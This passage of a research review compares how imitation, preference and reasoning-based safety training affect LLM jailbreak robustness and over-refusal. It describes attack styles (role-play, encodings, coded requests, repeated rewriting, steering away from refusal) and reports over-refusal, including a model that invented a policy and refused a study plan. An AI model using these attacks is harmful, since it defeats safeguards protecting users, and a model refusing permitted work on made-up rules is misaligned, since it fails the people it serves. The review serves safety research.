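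The training examples may not even need to be about safety. Wang and colleagues used 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to harm. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that matches "50 metres" with "walk" has missed the point of going. The researchers gave a frozen copy of the model a hint about each trick and trained the model, without the hint, to match the copy's token probabilities along its own answers. They then compared this with imitation on 5,000 safety examples, half harmful and half harmless, none of which used disguises. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the shares of unsafe or controversial answers on three sets of adversarial requests were:

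| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59% | 83% | 56% |
| Trick questions | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Safety examples | 38% | 83% | 52% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 25% | 73% | 46% |

On WildJailbreak, the safety examples didn't help, but the trick questions did. This would be expected if learning to refuse plain requests doesn't teach a model to refuse disguised ones, and if practice at looking past misleading wording partly makes up for that. The trick questions had a less consistent effect on Qwen3-4B, reducing unsafe answers from 82% to 64% on WildJailbreak but slightly increasing them on Strata-Sword. About 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and the researchers didn't test the training without those questions. They also changed the data and the training method together, so some of the benefit may have come from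 the on-policy method.

Their theory predicts limits to this kind of transfer. In simplified form, it bounds how far a rewording can shift the model's internal representation of a request:

shift ≤ ρ × (c × cos α + L × sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the change in wording, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of variation that training covered. The value of c falls as the model gets better at the trick questions, and L is the model's sensitivity to variation that training didn't cover. With c = 0.1 and L = 1, a fully covered rewording (α = 0°) can shift the representation by at most 0.1ρ. At α = 30°, the limit is 0.59ρ. Training on trick questions therefore guarantees little against a rewording that differs even moderately from what it covered. Wang and colleagues did not measure these angles in a real model, and the bound rests on a linear approximation. But the bound gives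 the coverage explanation a more plausible form, in which the data has to cover kinds of variation, and examples about homework or car washes can count.

### Over-refusal as the same failure in reverse

A model that relies on wording may answer a harmful request because the wording is unfamiliar, or refuse a harmless one because the wording resembles something it has learned to refuse. Zhou and colleagues also reworded the 250 safe requests in XSTest. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of them were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this was more common than switching from a safe to a harmful answer on the harmful requests. The two sets of requests covered different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

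Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers". These are the harmless parts of a harmful training request that the model learns to refuse along with the harmful parts, such as the filing cabinet in the burglary example or a phrase like "can you help me".

To test this, they rewrote the harmless twins of their training requests in three steps, each less similar to the original. The last step no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and only asked how to safely obtain documents from an office. With some helpful answers in the training mixture (α = 0.2), refusals fell from 71% for the original twins to 45% for the most distant versions after plain imitation, and from 67% to 32% after imitation in which each refusal followed a short compliant opening. The researchers applied the two methods to different Llama models, so the difference in refusal rates between them is weak evidence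 about the methods themselves. In the models' activations, the harmless requests that a model refused were also closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

The remedy again depends on the training examples. Xue and colleagues trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on refusals together with about 22,000 general instructions and helpful answers. It then refused 96% of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general instructions with just 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, it refused 1%. On one set of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from 96% to 56%, which is still high. On the three harmful test sets, the attack success rate rose from 0–1.4% to 2–8%. Both measures relied on matching stock refusal phrases, so the figures are approximate. But a drop from 96% to 1% is too large for phrase matching to explain, and the loss was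 the same in both runs.

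## Imitation, preference and reasoning compared on the same data

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models with each of three methods, using nearly the same training examples. They tested how often attacks succeeded against the nine resulting models, then looked for the internal parts that produced the refusals.

### The design

The researchers classify training methods by whether the model learns by comparing answers with rejected ones, and whether it learns to reason before answering. Plain imitation involves neither. Imitation with reasoning puts an explanation of why the request is harmful or safe before each answer. ORPO uses rejected answers but no reasoning. The study has no models that combine preference training with reasoning, because that would require chains of thought leading to harmful answers, which strong models often refuse to write. It also leaves out reinforcement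 learning, because the model generates its own training answers and so can't be trained on the same fixed dataset as the others.

Both kinds of imitation used 20,000 examples that Hu and colleagues had put together: 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. For ORPO, the team built 11,179 pairs of answers from BeaverTails. ORPO used nearly three times as many safety examples as the other methods and apparently none of the ordinary instructions, although the paper describes the training data as fixed.

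The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen may already have had some post-training. The researchers call it a reasoning model and had to switch its thinking mode on or off. Before they trained it, it also refused 17.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 0.4% for Gemma.

The team used 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 420 StrongREJECT prompts as attacks. The StrongREJECT prompts took seven forms, with 60 prompts in each: plain requests, four framings such as role-play, and two simple encodings. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers to these attacks were safe. It can't measure over-refusal, because a needless refusal is still a safe answer, so the team measured that by searching for stock refusal phrases.

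### Attack success and over-refusal

The first two columns of figures are attack success rates (ASR), and the last is over-refusal:

| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
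| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR in every comparison, although its lead over reasoning for Qwen on StrongREJECT prompts was well within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests than plain imitation did, so its lower ASR wasn't simply the result of refusing more requests of every kind.

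How well the training method predicts robustness depends on the test. On WildJailbreak, the ORPO models failed on 3% to 22% of requests, and all six imitation models failed on 35% to 48%. Knowing that a developer used ORPO therefore narrows the expected range a lot, but knowing whether the imitated answers contained reasoning hardly narrows it. Reasoning does matter on StrongREJECT, where models trained on it had an attack success rate of 4% to 8%, compared with 7% to 34% for plain imitation. Over-refusal rates were nearly the same across base models trained with ORPO, but ranged from 0.8% to 42.8% across those trained on reasoning.

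Even on StrongREJECT, the base model can matter as much as the method. Qwen after plain imitation (7.4%) did about as well as Gemma after imitation with reasoning (7.9%).

It isn't clear why reasoning helped so much on one test and so little on the other. One reason may be that a prompt's disguise can mislead the model's reasoning too, as happened in one transcript. A WildJailbreak prompt asked for social media posts hinting, in coded language, that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The Llama model reasoned that this was a request for persuasive creative writing, judged it safe and wrote the posts.

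After the same training, Gemma wrote out its reasoning for every kind of request, while Llama often skipped it and refused plain harmful requests directly. "Imitation with reasoning" therefore describes the training examples, but only partly describes how the models behaved.

Results also varied across the seven forms of the StrongREJECT prompts. After plain imitation, Llama complied with 65% of the role-play prompts and 56.7% of those that asked for an eager opening, but with only about 20% to 30% of the other attacks. Reasoning reduced the ASR for framings like these to between 10% and 17%, and ORPO blocked nearly everything. Qwen was instead weak against encoded prompts. It complied with more than 70% of them before training, and even after ORPO it answered 18.3% of those with the vowels removed. Those 11 failures out of 60 were most of the Qwen ORPO model's roughly 16 failures across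 all 420 prompts. With only 60 prompts per form, though, each of these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

### What changed inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues used difference-in-means to compute a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from imitation with reasoning. In Gemma, all three directions became more alike in layers 13 to 21, and those from plain imitation and ORPO were still close in the late layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.72. In Qwen, only the directions from plain imitation and ORPO became more alike in the middle layers. The length of the direction in Qwen, relative to the size of the activations, peaked in layers 22 to 30 after plain imitation and ORPO, but rose gradually through the whole network after imitation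 with reasoning.

The paper concludes that reasoning creates a qualitatively different route to refusal, but part of the difference between the directions could simply reflect what each model writes next, rather than how it decides whether to refuse. When the prompt ends, a model trained to reason first is about to write a chain of thought, while the other models are about to write a refusal or an answer.

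A direction shows that activations differ, but not which parts of the model cause the refusal. For that the team used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request and replaced the activation at one place with the activation from a harmless request. Then they measured how much this changed the gap between the model's raw scores for the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliant token:

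Δ = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

Here L is the gap between the two scores. Suppose L is 4 for a burglary request and −6 for a cake recipe, and copying the recipe's activation at layer 20 into the burglary run lowers that run's L to −1. The effect is (−1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.5, so replacing that one activation takes the model halfway from refusing to complying. If L instead rose to 5, the effect would be −0.1, so the original activation had been weakening the refusal.

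The team first patched whole layers and kept the five with the largest effects. Within these five, they examined the feed-forward layers and the attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. Patching every head would take too long, so they selected heads with a faster gradient-based estimate and then patched only those. The patching was still necessary because the estimate sometimes had the wrong sign.

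In Llama, the part with the largest effect after plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). The same head had a weaker effect after reasoning (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After reasoning, a single feed-forward layer dominated (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers.

In Gemma, by contrast, all the parts examined supported refusal to a similar degree after both imitation and ORPO (+0.24 to +0.47). After reasoning training, the effects were uneven, with one feed-forward layer at −0.44, another at +0.25 and almost no effect from the heads.

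In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effects after all three methods. They supported refusal after imitation and ORPO, but after reasoning the strongest one worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.36. After ORPO, the strongest attention head had an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the strongest feed-forward layer.

Both the method and the base model affect which parts carry a refusal, and no method left the same pattern in all three base models. The rankings are also less certain than they appear. When the team resampled the prompts for Gemma, the new rankings correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. This is partly to be expected if the refusal is spread evenly across the parts, because parts with nearly equal effects easily change places. But the measurements also vary between runs. In two runs of the same Gemma ORPO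 model with the same settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

### Three properties that no method combined

Nguyen and colleagues propose three properties that safety training should produce:

- Distributed encoding: the refusal doesn't depend on a few components.
- Separability: steering the model towards refusal doesn't damage its general ability.
- Correctability: developers can fix safety behaviour with small, local edits.

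They found no method that achieved all three properties, and called this a trilemma. To test the last two, they added the refusal direction to the activations at different strengths α and measured general ability with 200 MMLU questions.

Separability depended mainly on the base model. At strength α = 10, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0% in the version trained by imitation, from 31.5% to 4.0% in the reasoning version and from 28.5% to 0% in the ORPO version. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's accuracy stayed roughly level at α = 20 with all three training methods. The paper nevertheless concludes that ORPO fails on separability, because the ORPO version of Gemma refuses 31.6% of harmless requests. Refusal of harmless requests is a different criterion, and plain imitation does worse on it.

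How well steering corrected the models depended on which layers it targeted. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning, steering the layers where the refusal direction was largest reduced the WildJailbreak ASR from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering the layers with the largest effects in the patching experiment reduced it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The layers that matter most for a refusal are apparently not the best places to strengthen it. In the Qwen model trained by plain imitation, steering the layers where the direction was largest cut the ASR from 32.8% to 5.6%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 59% to 30%.

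Edits to single attention heads didn't work. They changed little in Gemma. Llama began repeating one word, but this failure is hard to interpret because the model also malfunctioned at α = 0, where it repeated the question instead of answering it. The formula adds nothing at that setting, so the steering software itself must have disturbed the model.

The steering results also give a little evidence about robustness to edits. The team steered two of the models away from refusal to reduce over-refusal. At α = −20, WildJailbreak ASR rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% for the Gemma ORPO model, but from 31.2% to 39.6% for the Qwen model trained by plain imitation. Steering weakened the ORPO model's refusals less, but the two models differ in both training method and base model. The team was also looking for a harmless edit, whereas an attacker would look for the most damaging one.

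"Trilemma" is too strong a word, because results from nine models can show only that these methods didn't produce the three properties together, not that the properties can't coexist. Correctability also has a drawback, since an attacker with the weights could change refusals with a small edit just as well as the developer could.

### Whether the internal differences explain the robustness

The models trained on reasoning had a distinctive internal mechanism for refusal, but they were not the hardest to attack. Plain imitation and ORPO produced the most similar refusal directions, yet their ASRs were usually the furthest apart. In Gemma, the clearest case, both methods also spread effects similarly evenly across components, but one version complied with 44.2% of WildJailbreak requests and the other with 3.4%. The component measurements largely missed whatever caused this difference.

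The paper also argues that plain imitation left Llama and Gemma vulnerable to role-play and similar framings because refusal depended on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. For Gemma, this conflicts with the paper's own finding that the effects were evenly spread. It argues that Qwen resisted such framings and was weak against encodings because feed-forward layers dominated. But Qwen was already weak against encodings before the team trained it. Nobody changed the components to check whether the vulnerability changed too, so the link between components and vulnerabilities is only a correlation across a handful of models.

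The behavioural result is stronger, but the data could explain part of it. The ORPO models saw more safety examples than the others, and only they saw rejected answers. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by DPO on larger sets made it more resistant to an attack that tells the model to avoid refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues set the weight of ORPO's comparison term to 0.1, and in the wallet example ordinary imitation then made up about 95% of the loss. Much of ORPO's advantage might therefore come from imitating more safe answers. Training a model by plain imitation on only the preferred answers from the 11,179 pairs would test this, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such model.

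All nine models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the ranking holds for models as large as the leading commercial ones.

### Adding reasoning to preference training

Hu and colleagues had already tested the missing combination of preference and reasoning, though only for its effect on behaviour. They trained a model to imitate reasoning, then had it write several answers to each disguised harmful request. Another model scored the reasoning and the final answer separately for harm. Each training pair contained a safer and a more harmful answer to the same request.

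The training used a weighted form of DPO:

L = w_reasoning × L_DPO(reasoning) + w_answer × L_DPO(answer)

The weights depend on how much the two responses in a pair differ in their reasoning and in their final answers. If the harm scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 3 points for the final answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Hu and colleagues introduced this weighting because the reasoning and the answer didn't match in about 15% of the failures they examined, such as when the model reasoned correctly and then answered harmfully.

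They tested the models on 20 kinds of rewording, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. The average ASR was:

| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Imitation, then DPO | Reasoning, then weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

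In three of the four models, the ranking of imitation, reasoning and preference training matches that of Nguyen and colleagues. The exception is Llama-2-7B, where preference training (DPO) did worse than reasoning because the model still failed on 26.4% of requests in other languages. Results for reasoning again fell in a narrow range, from 5% to 8%, while those for plain imitation ranged from 9% to 30%. Both studies trained on the same examples with the same GPT-4o reasoning, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

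The combination did best on every base model, but on two of them it beat ordinary DPO by less than half a point. The training data also differed, since the weighted version learned from disguised requests in WildJailbreak and ordinary DPO learned from pairs in BeaverTails. Hu and colleagues report that the weighted version still did better with Llama-3.1-8B when both used the same pairs, so the weighting seems to help a little.

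They also used pairs of answers written by Llama-2-7B to train the other models. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 1.7% when trained on these pairs, compared with 0.8% when trained on pairs it had written itself. A model's own answers seem to be better training data, but most of the benefit carried over between models.

### Preference training that did not help

Other comparisons show that a preference loss doesn't reliably strengthen refusals. One reason is that the preference pairs may teach a model what people like in a chat rather than when to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to chat preferences from a website where users vote on answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points from their level after imitation, or by 6.8 points if the last part of pretraining had included safety-related text.

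Even with safety pairs, DPO can have opposite effects on different base models. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained Arabic-capable models by imitation and then by DPO, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, imitation → DPO | Harmless requests refused, imitation → DPO |
|---|---|---|
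| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

After DPO, three models refused every type of request less often, while Llama refused every type more often. The use of DPO alone therefore didn't predict whether a model would refuse more or less. These figures count refusals, so they don't directly measure attack success.

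Two DPO runs on the same Llama model, with a slightly different set of pairs, varied even more. One refused 29.5% of harmless requests and the other 74.8%. The researchers had ordered the data files differently for the two runs, but the software reshuffled the examples, so the cause is uncertain. By comparison, repeating the imitation runs with different random seeds changed over-refusal by less than about one percentage point.

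In Hausa, a language of West Africa, DPO may have undone the earlier training, even though it seemed to make refusals more precise. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 translated and hand-corrected examples. Their automatic judge scored every version, including the original model, as refusing all 500 harmful requests. The original model got this score mostly because it couldn't write coherent Hausa; when asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, it rambled about the shop.

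After imitation, the model often refused in fluent Hausa, but it also refused 40.5% of harmless requests. DPO lowered that to 11.0%, and the refusal quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.02. The original model had scored 0.02 for quality and refused 9.6% of harmless requests, so DPO had brought the model almost back to where it started. The sample answers also suggest this, since the DPO model's reply about the candles again rambled about the shop. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse. Their results fit at least as well with DPO having erased most of what imitation had taught, or with the imitation-trained weights having been lost before DPO began.

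The Hausa study also shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading, because a judge that looks only for harmful content will count nonsense as safe. Nonsense is unlikely to explain Nguyen and colleagues' results, since their ORPO models could still answer many MMLU questions, but they report no check on the quality of the models' refusals.

DPO can also fail to change a model's behaviour at all. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to make a small Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used pairs from an existing dataset, the second paired the model's own harmful answers with good refusals, and the third used about 28,000 pairs from other developers. In the second attempt, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer almost perfectly on its training pairs, but it refused none of 16 new harmful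 requests. It even complied with all four of the training requests that the team tried.

The numbers from that run show how this can happen. DPO's reward for the refusals, β times their log-ratio, reached 0.85 at β = 0.1. The log-ratio was therefore 8.5, so the average refusal had become roughly 4,900 times as likely as before. But a given thirty-word refusal may start with a probability far below one in a billion, and much of the increase can come from its later words. If the first word hardly becomes more likely, the model still begins by complying. Menezes and colleagues also conclude that success on fixed pairs is weak evidence of what a model writes on its own.

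They then trained the model to imitate 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general instructions. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. This reverses the ranking from Nguyen and colleagues, possibly because the Portuguese model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests before this step. Comparing two answers may not be enough to teach refusal to a model that almost never refuses. ORPO, by contrast, has imitation built into its loss, and Hu and colleagues ran DPO on models that had already imitated refusals.

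Preference training can be enough for some models, however. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven existing models, including two versions of Zephyr, which is based on Mistral-7B. One version was trained to imitate general conversations, and the other had the same training followed by DPO. On 520 harmful requests with an instruction to open the answer agreeably, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the imitation version and 20% against the DPO version. When the requests were also encoded in Base64, the rates were 96% and 12%.

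That 84-point gap disappeared when the prompt kept the encoding but dropped the instruction about the opening. Both versions then had an ASR below 1%, perhaps because models this small can't do much with encoded text unless prompted to try. Testing only one of these prompts would have shown either a large advantage for DPO or none.

The other models in the comparison make it even harder to infer a model's robustness from its training. With the encoding and the instruction together, the ASR was 85% for another version of Mistral trained by imitation and only about 8% for Vicuna, which also learned by imitation but from Llama 2. Vicuna's rate was as low as that of the best DPO model in the study. The two models trained with RLHF, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had rates of about 23% and 1.5%. Like other comparisons of finished products, this one can't isolate the effect of each method, but these are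 the kind of models people download, and the ones trained by imitation varied widely in robustness.

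## Refusals trained by reasoning over written rules

A model that learns to refuse from examples alone must infer what the refused requests have in common. If the examples involve burglary and pickpocketing, it might learn to refuse requests for help with theft, or only requests that contain alarming words. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason over them, which should reduce the need for this inference. The hypothesis is that reasoning about why a request should be refused will help the model identify the same aim in unfamiliar wording. OpenAI argues that earlier models failed partly because they had to answer instantly and partly because they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

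If the hypothesis is right, this training should help most with disguised requests. It should also reduce over-refusal, because the model can check a request to "kill" a computer process against the rule on violence, which doesn't cover it.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI trained o1 by deliberative alignment, and GPT-4o by imitation and human feedback. OpenAI (2024) compared the two in its system card for o1. On a hard set of harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. o1 answered 94% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and GPT-4o answered 92.4%. When requests combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o only 48%, but o1 was slightly less safe on the harmful ones (96% against 99%).

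In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a comparison that included GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which had learned by methods similar to GPT-4o's. Higher scores are better in every row, and 1 is the maximum:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, most effective 10% of attacks per request | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Attacks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
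| Hard harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Newer attacks, developed against o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Newer attacks, developed against deep research | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Size alone can't explain o1's lead, because GPT-4.5 did no better than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT. But o1 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its general reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safety rules contributed. The lead also depends on the test. On the hard harmful requests, GPT-4o scored 12 points higher than it had in December while o1 stayed at 92%, which closed more than half of the original gap. Either GPT-4o had improved or the test had changed.

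The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that the attacks in OpenAI's original tests targeted models without this training, and predicted new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning. Newer attacks partly support this prediction. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also trained by deliberative alignment, gave safe answers to only 26% of the attacks developed against it, partly because testers had kept attacks that worked on it. On the same attacks, o1 led GPT-4o by 13 points, which is a fairer comparison because neither was the target. Its lead was 28 points on the attacks developed against deep research, a research tool. OpenAI later found that o3 and o4-mini resisted known attacks about as well as o1 did.

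OpenAI also reports that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. Its main example is a request for help with avoiding the police, written in a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, recognised the cipher as a trick, went through the relevant policy and refused. This suggests that reasoning can help with encoded requests by letting the model write out the plain version, which it then only has to recognise as a familiar kind of request.

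The same mechanism gives less protection when the text hides no plainer request, as with a question about how people made petrol bombs in the past. In Xu and colleagues' past-tense tests, the attack succeeded more often on o3 than on GPT-4o. A related weakness is that reasoning about a user's intent helps only as far as the wording reveals it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two prompts asked for the same information, and o3 complied fully with the one that could have had a legitimate purpose but flatly refused the one that sounded malicious.

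Reasoning may not carry over between languages either, at least in small models. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model with STAR-1, an open set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning over safety policies. Making the model safe in other languages required translating the chains of thought in the training data as well as the requests. This is one small project, and a model of o1's size may behave differently.

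A model can also recall its rules incorrectly. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over about 102,000 of its reasoning model's responses and found only 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model refused a user's request for a study plan for a university application because it reasoned that this would be academic cheating. Careful reasoning can't prevent such errors if the rule itself is wrong.

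### Seven teachers and six students

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from seven teacher models and tested all 42 pairings. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students weren't reliably safer, even after reinforcement learning. Weak teachers did reliably reduce their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half its score on mathematics and general knowledge.

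The students' refusals were also unstable. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. A significant fraction of the requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers in more than half of the samples. These failures were partly due to chance, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model answers a request safely five times out of eight, five independent tries will produce at least one unsafe answer about 90% of the time (1 − 0.625⁵).

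Pathmanathan and Huang looked for the source of the unsafe answers by comparing each student with the same model before it learned to reason. They averaged the KL divergence between the two versions over all the tokens of an answer. The average was lower for unsafe answers, which means the student behaved more like the earlier version when it produced them. The unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning, so the student had learned to write out deliberation, but this didn't always change the answer that followed.

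They used this pattern to choose among the eight answers. For each answer r, they took the activations h at its last token in both versions of the model and computed their cosine similarity:

s(r) = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ × ‖h_old‖)

Choosing the answer with the lowest s, the one least typical of the old model, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of increased the ASR by 46% to 87%. Selecting for the lowest s barely helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the students' tendency to return to earlier behaviour comes from the way they learned to reason.

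Pathmanathan and Huang nevertheless call deliberative alignment "deep", partly because it helped against the PAIR attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The attack success rate fell from 88% to 68% for a small Llama model and from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. But they compared the trained models with versions that had received no extra safety training, so training on plain refusals of the same requests might have helped just as much.

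### Direct refusals, rules and cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training on reasoned answers with training on plain refusals in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate three kinds of answer to 500 harmful requests. The first kind was the same short refusal every time, the second reasoned through detailed rules for the relevant type of harm, and the third reasoned from a brief general principle and some example cases.

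The argument for cases is that a rigid rule can miss the context. For example, an instructor might want students to practise attacking a simple website that the class runs. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would block the exercise, whereas a case could show why a controlled target matters.

The attack success rates on StrongREJECT requests were as follows:

| Model | Training | Plain requests | Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Persuasive wording |
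|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None added | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% |
| | Detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% |
| | Cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | None added | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| | Detailed rules | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| | Cases | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Direct refusals did better than reasoning over rules in every column, and cases did better than direct refusals in only one. For Deepthought, which already reasoned before it answered, the single refusal sentence cut the success rate of persuasive wording to 6%, compared with 40% for reasoning over rules. If knowing the reason for a refusal made it robust, reasoning over rules should have done better than direct refusals.

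Direct refusal also reduced helpfulness on XSTest the most. This is expected when every training request is harmful and every answer is the same, and Xue and colleagues saw a similar result after training on refusals alone. Some of the low ASR therefore comes from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The reasoning versions lost less helpfulness, so their advantage is mainly that they better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

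Training on cases did better than training on rules throughout, but direct refusals in the case-based set may account for part of the difference. That set still contained some refusals with no reasoning, which lower the attack success rate by themselves, whereas GPT-4o had filtered poor reasoning out of the rule-based set.

Jin and colleagues also put the rules or cases in the original models' prompts, without any training, and told the models to reason over them before answering. This made Llama-3-8B much easier to attack. Under repeated rewriting, its attack success rate rose from 44% to 78% with rules and 72% with cases. Deepthought's rate fell from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases. Llama often seems to have reasoned to the wrong conclusion, so giving rules to a model that can't apply them can make it less robust.

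Their final method, CADA, replaces imitation with reinforcement learning on reasoning from cases. The reward is −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with any reasoning. Under repeated rewriting, CADA lowered Llama's ASR to 20%, compared with 30% after imitation, and Llama answered slightly more XSTest requests than it had before training. Deepthought's ASR was still 76%. They also tried DPO with a reasoned refusal as the better answer and a direct refusal as the worse one, which reduced Llama's ASR only to 38%. Neither answer in these pairs was harmful, so this result is weak evidence about preference training in general.

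### Training a model to judge its own answers

A model that understands the rules should be able to tell whether an answer breaks them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, asked models to classify answers as harmful or harmless. They scored the models by F1, which combines how many unsafe answers a model catches with how often its warnings are correct. Training on STAR-1 lowered the score of all three models they tested. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71 to 54, below the 60 expected from guessing, even though the same training had made its own answers much safer.

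They then reversed the procedure and trained models only to judge:

1. The model writes eight answers to each request.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, with a list of safety rules, explains whether an answer is safe and gives a verdict.
3. For each harmful request, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer.
4. The model learns to reproduce the explanation and the verdict.

The training includes no practice at refusing. The table compares the results with those of STAR-1. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. Fortress is another set of adversarial requests.

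| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None added | 50.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 90.8% |
| | Reasoning over rules | 2.9% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 77.2% |
| | Judging answers | 7.0% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama 8B | None added | 44.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% | 96.0% |
| | Reasoning over rules | 0.0% | 18.4% | 26.2% | 86.8% |
| | Judging answers | 1.6% | 13.6% | 18.6% | 92.0% |
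| Qwen 14B | None added | 41.2% | 44.4% | 52.6% | 95.6% |
| | Reasoning over rules | 0.6% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 94.0% |
| | Judging answers | 0.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% | 98.0% |

Judging was better than rule-based reasoning on disguised requests and caused less over-refusal, but it was no better on plain requests. The WildJailbreak comparison is biased toward judging, because 2,000 of the requests used to train that method came from the same dataset. Fortress is a fairer test, and judging still led by 8 to 11 points on it.

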